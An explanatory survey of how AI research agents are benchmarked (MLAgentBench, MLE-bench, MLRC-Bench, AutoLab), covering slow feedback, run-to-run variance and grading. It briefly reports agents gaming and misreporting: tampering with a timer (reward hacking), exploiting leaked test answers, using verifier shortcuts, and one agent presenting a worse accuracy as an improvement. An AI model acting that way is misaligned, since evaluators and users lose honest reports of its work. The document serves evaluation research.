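# Evaluating AI agents on open-ended research when feedback is slow or hard to grade

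## Why research is hard to turn into a test

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every system. For language models, the tasks have mostly been questions with known answers. More recently, researchers have tried to build benchmarks for scientific research, where the system has to choose experiments, run them and draw a conclusion from the results. These benchmarks test *agents*, which are language models that work in steps and use tools such as a code editor, a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer) or the interface of a laboratory.

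A test is most informative when evaluators can repeat it quickly and easily tell good results from bad ones. Research makes both difficult. An experiment may take weeks, which limits how often it can be repeated, and a new finding has no answer key to check it against. Much of the design of research benchmarks is a response to one of these two problems.

### The parts of an agent benchmark

The LessWrong forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a small test that has nearly all the parts of an agent evaluation. It tests Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The *task* is to make a neural network train faster while it still correctly labels 94% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The *environment*, which is whatever the agent acts on and gets results from, is a computer with a graphics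 processor. The *budget* is 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) in each of five runs, and the *score* is the training time. The agent also receives a *baseline*, a working solution that it has to improve, which here is a program that takes 1.98 seconds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat that program, so the testers gave them a slower one that takes 2.59 seconds. Even in this clearly defined test, the three models did not all have the same baseline.

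The *harness* is the software between the model and the environment that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. In the CIFAR-10 test, it is a bare loop with a command line and Python. Commercial harnesses do much more, and *Work Agents* (2026) advises against crediting a benchmark score to the model alone, because the harness, tools and budget also affect it.

A *verifier*, a program that scores results automatically, is enough to grade how fast a program runs. A careful verifier uses *held-out data*, which the agent never sees. For example, *AutoLab* (2026), a set of research and engineering tasks, gives the agent a practice scoring script but withholds the inputs used for the final score. Many benchmarks also include a *reference solution*, written by an expert or of a kind that an expert would recognise. It gives graders a point of comparison and proves that the task is solvable.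 Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses the need for this proof, because when a strong model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task itself is usually flawed. A written paper needs a different kind of grading, commonly with a *rubric*, a list of specific conditions that a grader checks one by one, such as whether each number in the paper traces back to a recorded output. The grader is often a *model judge*, meaning another language model.

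Scores can mislead. An agent asked to speed up a network's training might tamper with the timer instead, which raises its score without the intended improvement. This is *reward hacking*. A model can also pass without doing the work because the answer was in its training data, which is *contamination*. And the test may measure the wrong thing. Many tests use a *proxy*, a task that stands in for something too slow, costly or vague to test. For example, how fast an agent can get a network to learn CIFAR-10 is a proxy for its skill at AI research. A test's *validity* is how far its scores support the conclusions drawn from them, and the record so far is poor. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) used a checklist to assess ten agent benchmarks and found seven with faults in the tasks and seven with faults in how they judged the outcome.

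### Slow feedback and uncertain grades

*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) names three conditions behind many recent successes of research agents: a bounded domain, a short evaluation loop and an automatic objective. Its example is AutoResearch, which edits one file of training code, trains for at most five minutes and reads off a single number. All three conditions are weaker in academic research. Slow evaluation and the lack of an automatic objective cause most of the difficulty for an evaluator, and they are best treated as separate problems because each can occur without the other.

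Feedback on proofs in a formal language is neither slow nor hard to grade. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent program accepted the full proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds and another in just under 28 minutes, both on large machines. People still had to judge whether the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis. This is one of four criteria listed in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the community relied on experts in Lean and number theory for it. Even so, certification took about a day. A checker cannot establish whether a theorem was worth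 proving, though nobody doubted that this one was.

A laboratory measurement can be just as easy to grade but far slower to get. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) uses published experiments with aims such as a more active enzyme or a better catalyst. A design counts as a success if its measurement meets a threshold, but someone has to make the enzyme before it can be measured. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) notes that physical experiments "cost time and consume scarce materials".

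Feedback can also be fast when the work is hard to grade. In *Into the Unknown*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write follow-up papers to fifteen recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. The experiments run on a computer, so an agent soon learns whether its code works, but not whether its paper is good. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a model judge checked each of the 135 submissions four times against a tree of yes-or-no conditions, and a condition could still come out as undetermined.

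Feedback on a new theory may be both slow and hard to grade. Abdelmoneum and colleagues point to "sleeping beauties", papers whose importance the field recognises only years later. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but they drew little notice until 1900. An evaluator in 1867 could have checked his arithmetic but would have had no good way to score the theory.

More funding helps somewhat with slow feedback because it pays for more laboratories, but it helps much less when experts cannot agree on how to grade a result.

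### What slow feedback costs

An agent doing research works in rounds, each of which consists of planning an experiment, getting its result and deciding what to do next. If each experiment takes ten minutes on a computer, a 12-hour run has room for 72 rounds, ignoring the agent's thinking time. If each experiment is instead a laboratory assay (a standard measurement on a sample) that takes two weeks, 72 rounds would take 144 weeks, or about two years and nine months. By then, few people would still care how the tested model had done.

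One run is not enough either, because an agent's results can vary between runs with the same setup. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve configurations of model, harness and sampling settings ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. In one pair of runs, the model produced the same 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run put its patch in the wrong place, while the second fixed the bug. Across all 500 tasks, the best and worst of ten runs with the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration.

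Repeating the runs averages this out, but slowly. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the share of successes in n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. The table shows the results for an agent with a true success rate of 50%, assuming the runs are done one after another.

| Runs of one task | 95% margin | Time at 12 hours a run | Time at one year a run |
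|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±57 points | 36 hours | 3 years |
| 10 | ±31 points | 5 days | 10 years |
| 100 | ±10 points | 50 days | 100 years |

*RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots, recommends at least 100 runs before drawing any conclusion about a single task. Evaluators often stop at three. An agent that succeeds half of the time has a 1/8 chance of passing all three runs and a 1/8 chance of failing all three, so it looks either perfect or hopeless in a quarter of cases. *Mid-Harness* (2026) used three runs per task because of cost, although the median task took the agent only about 7 minutes on one of its benchmarks and 10 on the other.

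Comparing two agents takes even more runs. By the standard formula, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level needs about n = 15.7 (σ/δ)² runs of each agent, where σ is the standard deviation of the score from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 points for runs of 500 tasks, so detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36. Scores vary more on a laboratory benchmark with six tasks because each run averages over fewer tasks. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, σ is about 20 points, and detecting even a 10-point difference takes about 65 runs of each agent.

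A laboratory can run experiments in parallel, and a plate of 96 samples need not take much longer than one sample. This saves calendar time but not material. It also adds no rounds, because an agent cannot learn from a result in time to change another experiment in the same batch. In Wen and Liu's benchmark, ten configurations of model and harness each attempted six campaigns three times, and these 180 trials used 27,660 measurements. The measurements cost almost nothing because they came from old records or, in one campaign, from a fitted model. Even with nearly free measurements, only one trial separated the top two configurations, which passed 13 and 12 of their 18 trials. Wen and Liu expect that a future version with a live laboratory would have too little capacity to give every agent its full budget. They propose giving full budgets first to the agents that look strong enough and estimating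 the others' performance partly from incomplete runs.

### Physics problems with exact answers

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an evaluator can learn when feedback is quick and answers are easy to grade. The team asked specialists in theoretical physics for problems from current research with solutions that the contributor already knew and that were simple to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. They received fifty. One problem is to calculate the Page time, a quantity from black hole theory, in a four-dimensional model. A published paper treats a similar problem in five dimensions, so the solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care at the points where they become singular. One of the paper's authors took about a day to solve the problem.

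Grading such answers is complicated because physicists can write the same formula in many ways. Chandra and colleagues put specific values into the problems, such as a mass, a frequency or a velocity, so that each answer was a number instead of a formula. They did this to avoid relying on a model to judge whether two formulas were equal, which would have added a source of error.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the company's Codex harness with web access, got 49 of the 50 problems right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without the web it got 46. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46 with or without the web, and the weakest agent with web access, GLM 5.3, got 21. The team at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the experts then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors in them. Answer keys can contain their writers' mistakes, and on problems this hard the agent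 may calculate more accurately than the experts do.

Each agent attempted the fifty problems only once, to save time and money. If the problems are treated as a sample from a larger pool, 49 successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%, which is still a strong result. Agents can now do concrete calculations in theoretical physics about as well as world experts, and across more topics than any one expert could cover.

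However, this result is about calculations, and the rules that made the problems gradable also excluded much of what physicists do. The organisers advised contributors to publish important results directly instead of donating them. The remaining problems could be solved with known techniques and had been written by people who knew that an answer existed. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a physicist must first build a theory, find a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation. In their experience, which they say they cannot quantify, agents are poor at switching to a related problem when the original is too hard, and when asked for new problems, they dwell on details that a physicist would find dull.

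Experimental science also requires decisions that never come up in such a test, including which experiment should get the last of the material and when the evidence is good enough to stop. Wan and Zhu test decisions of this kind, and Opus 5.5 averages 40.2 points out of 100 on their test. Its most common error of judgment is to accept an explanation without running an experiment that could distinguish it from the alternatives. The two scales are not comparable (Wan and Zhu give a whole run zero if it misses one core item), so the gap between the scores does not measure how much skill is missing. Still, it would be rash to assume that an agent with one ability has the other.

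### Three responses

Benchmark builders have mostly responded in one of three ways. One is to choose a field where feedback is fast. Machine learning is the obvious choice because its experiments are programs, and *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with 13 tasks. Evaluators can then repeat runs and often score them automatically. The drawback is weaker validity, since skill at tuning a neural network may be a weak guide to skill at chemistry.

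Others keep the open-ended output and try to judge it more systematically. They break the question of whether a paper is good into many small conditions, as in the rubrics for replications of published papers, and have a judge grade each one separately. Anthropic recommends checking model judges frequently against human experts, who may themselves disagree about what counts as comprehensive. A rubric can make grades more consistent, but consistent grades don't establish that work meeting its conditions is good science. That is harder to determine when nobody has yet done the work the agent is attempting.

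The remaining approach is to build a cheap copy of an expensive laboratory. In a *replay*, the agent requests an experiment and the environment immediately returns a measurement that a real laboratory recorded earlier, so the agent can request only experiments that somebody has already run. A simulation fitted to the laboratory's records can also predict the results of other experiments, but the evaluator has to trust that the fit holds for them.

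## MLAgentBench: machine-learning experiments as a stand-in for science

In 2023, four researchers at Stanford University released MLAgentBench, which tests research ability on machine-learning experiments. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, Huang, Vora and colleagues explain that testing an agent that makes its own decisions and interacts freely with its environment may be slow and expensive, and the results may be hard to quantify. They chose machine learning because its experiments are short, run on a computer and have clear metrics, such as a model's accuracy. The work is still open-ended, because the agent can rewrite any part of the program.

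Huang and colleagues hoped to add tasks from other sciences later. Until someone does, anyone who treats the scores as evidence about research in general is assuming quite a lot:

- Skill at planning and interpreting machine-learning experiments carries over to other fields. Language models learn from huge amounts of public machine-learning code, while much laboratory know-how exists only in the heads of the people who work there.
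- Choosing among cheap experiments takes the same judgment as choosing among expensive ones. An agent that can afford fifty attempts may get by on trial and error, but a chemist with enough material for six can't.
- Better research shows up as a better number. A biologist may want to know why a drug works, and a model that predicts its effects more accurately need not explain them.
- Somebody else has already found the question, collected the data and chosen the metric.

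None of these is obviously true. The last is false for much of science, and for a good deal of machine learning too.

### How a task works

Each task has a written description and a folder of files. The description gives the goal, the metric and the form of the answer, such as a file with the predicted probabilities for every test example. It may also limit model size or training length. The folder holds the training data, the test data without its labels and usually some starter code. In the CIFAR-10 task, for example, the starter code trains a simple image classifier, and the agent has to improve on it by more than 10%.

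Small omissions in a task's description can ruin the task. During the benchmark's development, an agent working on a Parkinson's disease dataset tried to increase its prediction error because the description didn't say that lower was better.

The agent can read, write, copy and edit files, undo an edit, run any Python script and declare a final answer. It also has some compound actions, including one that calls a second language model to summarise a long file. After each action, the environment returns text, such as the contents of a file or the output of a training run. The run ends when the agent submits its answer or reaches a limit on time or actions. In the 2023 experiments, agents using Anthropic's Claude 1 had 50 actions, while those using OpenAI's GPT-4 had 30 because GPT-4 cost more.

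The environment records a trace of each run, with every action, every result and a snapshot of the working folder after each step. The final evaluation scripts are in a separate folder that the agent cannot see. Huang and colleagues count a run as a success if its final result beats the baseline's average performance by more than 10%. They also measure efficiency in tokens and time. A run cost only a few dollars in 2023, but failed runs raise the cost of each success. If a $3 run succeeds one time in ten, each success costs $30 on average.

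Evaluators can also use the trace to assess the agent's reasoning, which the team found more helpful for improving agents than a single score. They considered having GPT-3.5 check the traces against a rubric, with items such as whether the agent got stuck debugging, but thought a model's judgments too unreliable. They read the traces themselves instead, for the CIFAR-10 task only. About 40% of the Claude 1 runs got stuck debugging, and in about 20% the agent made things up. One agent reported its accuracy of 26.35% as an improvement, although the baseline's 51.80% was listed just above. GPT-4 mostly avoided both problems and failed more often because of a bad plan. A success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures, although a developer would fix them in different ways.

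### Results of the 2023 and 2024 versions

The 2023 version has 15 tasks, and the best agent tested on it used GPT-4. According to Huang and colleagues, that agent succeeded in almost 90% of runs on a well-established dataset but in as few as 10% on recent challenges from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. It never succeeded on BabyLM, a research challenge to train a language model on about as many words as a child hears. The team ran the agent eight times on each task, so these rates are rough. An agent with a true success rate of 30% would fail all eight runs about 6% of the time.

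The version published in 2024 has 13 tasks, probably because the team dropped two that had no numerical score. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on it, and the best agent, using Claude 3 Opus, had an average success rate of 37.5%. Its rates ranged from 100% on well-established older datasets to 0% on recent Kaggle challenges. Because both the tasks and the models changed between versions, the difference between the two versions' scores does not measure progress.

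In both versions, the agents did best on old datasets and worst on recent challenges, the pattern contamination would produce. CIFAR-10 dates from 2009, and the web has many programs that do well on it. A model trained on the web may be able to write such a program from memory, with hardly any experimenting. It could not do this for a competition that began after its training data ended, and some of the recent challenges may have begun that late.

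But the old tasks were also easier. Two of them are introductory Kaggle exercises, whereas researchers had not yet agreed on the best approach to BabyLM. The baselines also varied. On four tasks in the 2023 version, including both introductory exercises, the starter code did not run by itself, so the team compared the agent with a trivial guess. A 10% improvement is easy over a coin toss but impossible over a baseline that is already 92% accurate. Knowing a field's standard methods also isn't cheating, since a human expert would use them on CIFAR-10 too.

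To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator could give the same tasks to models with different training cutoffs, or disguise familiar tasks so that a model is less likely to recognise them. Researchers at OpenAI tried disguising tasks in a larger benchmark of their own.

### MLE-bench and the human leaderboard

For *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) selected 75 past Kaggle competitions by hand from 586 candidates. They wanted to understand how agents might speed up AI development, so machine-learning tasks were much closer to their real subject than they would be for a benchmark of science in general. Agents start from scratch, without a baseline to improve, and have 24 hours and one GPU for each competition. Even with machine learning as a fast proxy, a single pass through the benchmark takes 1,800 GPU-hours.

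Kaggle often keeps its test labels secret, so the team usually set aside a tenth of the public training data as a new test set. They then compare the agent's score with the original competitors' scores and award medals by Kaggle's rules, which depend on the number of competing teams.

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
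| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, for example, 200th place earns a bronze medal and 14th place a gold. The main score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. This is a demanding standard, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 Kaggle competitions. The comparison with human competitors is not quite fair, though, because agents can use methods invented after the older competitions took place.

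OpenAI's o1-preview was the best model in 2024, winning medals in 16.9% of attempts. Given eight attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of competitions. The harness also made a large difference. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, but in only 0.8% with the harness from MLAgentBench. AIDE was built for Kaggle competitions and repeatedly revises its programs to improve them, while the MLAgentBench harness tended to end its runs early.

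To test for contamination, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide where the competitions came from. GPT-4o's medal rate hardly changed, at 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. They also measured the model's familiarity with each competition, using the probability it assigned to the text of the competition page and popular discussion posts, and found no correlation with its performance. This is decent evidence against crude copying. But the margins of error are wide enough to allow a real drop of up to about 2.4 points, more than a quarter of the score, and a model might still recognise a competition from its data. GPT-4's base model had continued a well-known Kaggle dataset from memory when the team gave it the first few rows.

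### MLE-bench in late 2026

Agents have improved greatly since then. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) put the best medal rate at over 60% by early 2026. In October, *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported 78.2% with a system that needed only six hours per competition. Two agents take turns in a shared folder, and the system clears the active agent's memory at each handover. Li, Zhang and colleagues had noticed that an agent's responses get shorter and its gains smaller in a long session.

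The specialised harnesses that helped a lot in 2024 may now reduce performance. Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek's own harness with a specialised one from *ScienceFlow* (2026) on 16 of the competitions. The specialised harness raised an older DeepSeek model's medal rate from 16.7% to 25.0% but lowered a newer one's from 77.1% to 68.8%, even with four times as long to work.

The exact ranking of the best systems is less reliable than the overall rise in scores. The public leaderboard of *MLE-bench* has an entry of 77.78% from February 2026, but it is marked for known leakage because its developers said their agent had used leaked test answers. The best unmarked entries were at 61.33% in the middle of that month. The mark depends on what developers disclose, so its absence is only weak evidence that an agent did not use leaked answers. Four of the 75 competitions have files that give away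 answers or make a near-perfect score trivial. In one, agents must predict which requests for a free pizza succeeded, but a data field names the giver. Exploiting all four could raise an agent's medal rate by up to 5.3 percentage points. The maintainers have put off fixing these problems until a second version of the benchmark to avoid invalidating old entries.

Agents can also find answers elsewhere. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent searching the web may find the winning solution to the competition it is working on, and that a ready-made knowledge base may contain it too. They report that the leaderboard has stopped taking new entries while its maintainers work out how to keep results fair and comparable. Some developers no longer compare their results with the leaderboard. *Praxist* (2026), for example, compares its system only with others run on the same hardware.

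Legitimate knowledge of similar problems also helps a great deal. Jin and colleagues had an agent write notes on the winning solutions to 148 competitions, then gave the notes to a system working on 12 others. They excluded any source that could have drawn on the 12 test competitions, such as a later edition of the same contest. The notes more than doubled the system's average normalised score. An agent can therefore owe much of its success to past solutions without having seen the answer to its current task, which is another reason for caution in attributing the pattern in MLAgentBench to contamination.

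Medals are also a coarse measure, because an agent that reliably finishes just below the bronze threshold gets no credit. In a comparison in *MLE-World* (2026), AIDE won gold in 11.8% of runs and another method, Fusion, in 5.9%, a difference of only three runs. But Fusion submitted valid entries more often and ranked 10.4 percentile points higher on average against the human competitors.

A good medal rate on MLE-bench also doesn't guarantee success elsewhere in machine learning. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2026) tested three agent harnesses with GPT-5-generation models on medical-imaging challenges. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts, although one of the harnesses, R&D-Agent, had won medals in 35% of attempts on MLE-bench with GPT-5. Those models are now old, and today's may do much better.

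### MLRC-Bench and the need for new methods

A Kaggle competitor can often win a medal by applying known methods well. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) instead uses seven competitions from machine-learning conferences, chosen to require new methods. The problems include making a model forget part of its training data and predicting rainfall from satellite images. The agent receives a working baseline and may change only the code for the method. It can test versions on development data, and the version that does best there is then scored on a hidden test set.

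The score measures how much of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry the agent closes:

score = 100 × (agent − baseline) / (best human − baseline)

If the baseline is 60% accurate, the best human entry 80% and the agent 62%, the agent scores 10. A result worse than the baseline gives a negative score, and the formula sets no lower limit. The table gives the scores of two of the five models tested, using the best of eight attempts.

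| Competition | Gemini (experimental, December 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall prediction | 43.1 | 14.6 |
| Recovering backdoor triggers | 12.9 | 39.9 |
| Machine unlearning | 5.6 | −94.7 |
| Merging language models | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Product recommendation | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Locating actions in video | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Learning from few examples | −1.1 | −4.9 |
| Average | 9.3 | −5.2 |

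Gemini had the highest average of any agent, 9.3%, but without rainfall prediction it would be 3.7%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents did well on rainfall because similar solutions are easy to find online, a problem they had tried to avoid. Claude had the lowest average because of one task, unlearning, on which even the best of its eight attempts did far worse than the baseline. Without that task, the two models would be almost level, at 9.9% and 9.7%. Seven tasks are too few for an average to mean much, and these models date from 2024, so the 9.3% doesn't show what agents can do now.

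Good ideas were not enough for these agents to do well. GPT-4o's average score fell from 5.4 to 3.5 when the team gave it ideas from top competitors and published papers, although over repeated attempts human ideas raised its chance of closing at least 5% of the gap. Implementation seems to have been a large part of the problem, since the Gemini agent fixed only 17.2% of the errors it hit when running its code.

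Zhang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1 to rate the agents' solutions on qualities such as rigour and innovativeness. The innovativeness ratings had almost no correlation with actual performance (−0.06). The agents generally did worse than the baseline on the objective measures, but o1 often rated their work favourably, so an evaluator who saw only the ratings would have overestimated how well the research was going.

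## AutoLab: scoring long experiments against an expert's solution

*AutoLab*, released in June 2026, scores agents much as MLRC-Bench does, but most of its 36 tasks are outside machine learning. In fifteen, the agent must speed up ordinary software, such as a sorting routine or a search engine, and in four it must write faster programs for graphics processors in Nvidia's CUDA language. Ten are puzzles, such as designing a circuit that sorts 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The other seven are machine-learning tasks, including training a language model from scratch. Senior researchers and engineers contributed the tasks, based on problems from their own work.

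Each task starts with a program that is correct but deliberately slow or weak. The agent has 2 to 12 hours, depending on the task, to edit, run and test it. A verifier then runs the final version on held-out inputs and converts the result to a score from 0 to 1. The scale is set by the starting program's result and the result of a reference solution that a human expert wrote and the agent never sees. Using a common scale lets evaluators average results measured in different units, such as seconds and percentages.

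### Two scales

AutoLab uses two formulas. Let B be the result of the starting program, R the expert's result and x the agent's, and suppose that lower is better. Fifteen tasks, including all seven in machine learning, have a linear scale:

score = (B − x) / (B − R)

The other 21, nearly all of them tests of speed, have a logarithmic one:

score = ½ × log(B/x) / log(B/R)

Anything below 0 counts as 0, and anything above 1 counts as 1.

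Suppose the starting program takes 100 seconds, the expert's takes 40 and the agent's takes 55. The agent has saved 45 of the 60 seconds that the expert saved, so it would score 0.75 on the linear scale. AutoLab uses the logarithmic scale for running times, and on that scale the agent scores 0.33. Matching the expert scores 1 on the linear scale but 0.5 on the logarithmic one, so agents that beat the expert can score higher. To score 1 on the logarithmic scale, the agent has to square the expert's speed-up. The expert made this program 2.5 times as fast, so the agent would have to make it 6.25 times as fast, finishing in 16 seconds.

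Speed-ups can be so large that a linear scale would hide most of the differences between them. In a task on the Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing, the starting program takes 10 seconds and the expert's takes 0.001 seconds. If an agent's program took 0.1 seconds, it would still be 100 times slower than the expert's. It would score 0.99 on a linear scale, but it scores 0.25 on the logarithmic scale.

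The mixture of scales makes the overall average hard to interpret. An agent that matched the expert on every task would average roughly 0.7. The upper fixed point also isn't always the expert's result. In the language model training task, the expert's model has a perplexity of about 23 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). An agent has to reach 18 to score 1, and would score 0.29 if it matched the expert.

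Agents can also cheat a verifier that measures speed. Before release, the AutoLab team had an agent look for shortcuts in each task, then repaired or removed any task the agent could pass without a real improvement. A submission scores zero if it fails a correctness test or changes a protected file.

### Agents that stop too early

In the first tests on AutoLab, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68 and the next best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 0.50. One task was to speed up attention, a central calculation in most language models. In its best run, Opus made 44 rounds of changes in about 40 minutes and cut the running time from 750 milliseconds to 18. The expert's solution took 100. GPT-5.4 often submitted after very little experimenting and averaged 0.36. Other models kept working until time ran out and never submitted a final program. About a quarter of all runs by the 11 main models scored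 zero. The team found that persistence predicted an agent's final score better than the quality of its first attempt did.

A model's persistence depends partly on the harness. On 25 of the tasks, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 with a lightweight harness and 0.64 with one that instructed it to keep optimising. A model that scores low might therefore have done much better if prompted to continue.

### Average-of-three and best-of-three

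In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer or comparable models on the same 36 tasks. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 756 runs, all with Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness. The study cost about $100,000 in model use. The table gives each model's average-of-three (the mean score of its three runs on a task) and best-of-three (the highest of the three), both averaged over the 36 tasks.

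| Model | Average-of-three | Best-of-three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.729 |
| LongCat 2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 |

The top and bottom models are 0.237 apart on average score but only 0.122 apart on best-of-three, because the weaker models are less consistent. Suppose one model scores 0.8 in all three runs, while another scores 0.8 twice and then zero because its last program doesn't work. Both have a best-of-three of 0.8, but their averages are 0.80 and 0.53. DeepSeek V4 Pro had this problem, scoring zero in 13 of its 57 runs on a subset of 19 tasks.

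Taking the best of three runs also favours models whose scores vary more between runs. If a model's scores follow a normal distribution, its best of three will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above its mean, so if two models have the same mean, the more variable one will score higher on average.

Still, best-of-three is the right measure for a user who can tell which run is best. Li and colleagues estimate that a run cost about $90 with Opus 4.7 and $16.50 with GPT-5.5. Three GPT-5.5 runs therefore cost just over half as much as one Opus run, and the best of the three scores slightly higher on average (0.772 against 0.739). This works on AutoLab because the verifier's scores show which run is best. If the runs produced papers on a new theory, somebody would have to read all three and might choose the wrong one.

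The setup still affects the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.50 in the original AutoLab tests but 0.65 on the same tasks in Li and colleagues' study. They used a different harness and told the agents to make full use of their time, and either change could have raised the score. When they compared Claude Code with other well-developed harnesses on three of the models, no model's average changed by more than 0.055 and the ranking stayed the same. The harness probably matters most when it is a poor one that lets the agent give up.

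The time budget can also change the ranking. Bespoke Labs, the company that runs AutoResearchExam, a benchmark of 29 machine-learning tasks, tracked agents over 24 hours and found that their order depended on the cutoff time.

### Three measures of how an agent works

A final score doesn't show whether an agent had poor ideas, wrote faulty code or threw away a good result. To tell these problems apart, Li and colleagues had the agents save a version of their program in every round. The researchers then calculated three measures from the run's logs and the verifier's score for each version, without a model judge.

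*Solution framing* measures how soon an agent finds a good solution. It takes the best score so far at each of the first 20 versions, carrying the last value forward if the run is shorter. It then averages these scores over versions 1–5, 6–10 and 11–20 and takes the mean of the three averages, so early progress counts for more. An agent that reaches 0.6 immediately and stays there gets 0.6, while one that stays at zero for ten versions and then reaches 0.6 gets 0.2.

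*Execution* measures how reliably the agent turns its changes into working programs. Each version after the starting program earns 1 if it runs and passes any correctness test, and 0 if it doesn't. Failed attempts to compile the code reduce a working version's credit to 0.85 after one failure and to 0.5 after four or more.

*Feedback control* measures whether the agent keeps its gains and recovers from mistakes. The first part is the final score divided by the highest score during the run. The second part counts only if the score ever fell, and measures how much of the loss the agent recovered and how many versions it needed. For example, an agent might fall from 0.7 to 0.5, get back to 0.7 two versions later and finish there. It gets 1 for the first part and 0.5 for the second, or 0.75 overall.

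These calculations are reproducible, but they measure less than their names imply. Solution framing measures how quickly the score rises, so an excellent idea with a bug looks like a bad idea. An agent can get full marks for feedback control by submitting one version and stopping.

The second problem affects the study's main comparison, between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
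|---|---|---|
| Average-of-three | 0.663 | 0.652 |
| Solution framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Share of its best score reached by the first version | 45% | 84% |
| Versions evaluated per run | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| Recovery after a fall in score | 0.61 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini have almost the same total score and identical scores for solution framing. GPT-5.5 is better at producing working code. Gemini scores higher for feedback control, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is mainly because it kept its best result and had few setbacks. It evaluated only two or three versions per run, so it had few chances to make things worse, and when its score did fall, it recovered less well than GPT-5.5. A developer who looked only at the three main measures might try to improve the wrong model's response to feedback.

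Scores on these measures also differ by type of task. On CUDA tasks, agents had trouble finding good solutions (0.370 for solution framing) but usually kept the ones they found (0.924 for feedback control). On machine-learning tasks, nearly every version ran (0.985 for execution), but agents kept their gains less reliably (0.743 for feedback control).

One reason may be that feedback in machine learning is noisy. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to choose training examples that would make a small language model better at following instructions. It tested an early selection on 50 questions and got 52%, compared with 48% for the original model. With 50 questions, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the difference could easily have been chance. The agent still spent six more rounds trying to reproduce it. A later test with 541 questions showed that its selections had been making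 the model worse. Its best result came from training on only eight examples, which left performance about where it had started.

AutoResearchExam addresses a related problem by grading agents on a hidden test, as MLRC-Bench does.

### Memory and transferred tricks

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents learn from experience. About halfway through a run, they restarted the agent with its current program but without its memory, notes or code comments, and compared its next version with that of an agent that had kept them. Across 32 tasks, memory improved the next version for six of the seven models, with gains from 0.036 for Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat 2.0. Memory was sometimes harmful. In one case, DeepSeek had tried a strong algorithm once, found it slow and dropped it, while the agent without this memory tried the algorithm again and got it to work.

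In another experiment, each model wrote down lessons from one task and used them on others of the same type. DeepSeek's average score on the new tasks rose by 0.093, and none of its runs scored zero any longer. Gemini's average fell by 0.017. DeepSeek's notes emphasised checking constraints and going back to earlier versions, which are sensible in almost any project.

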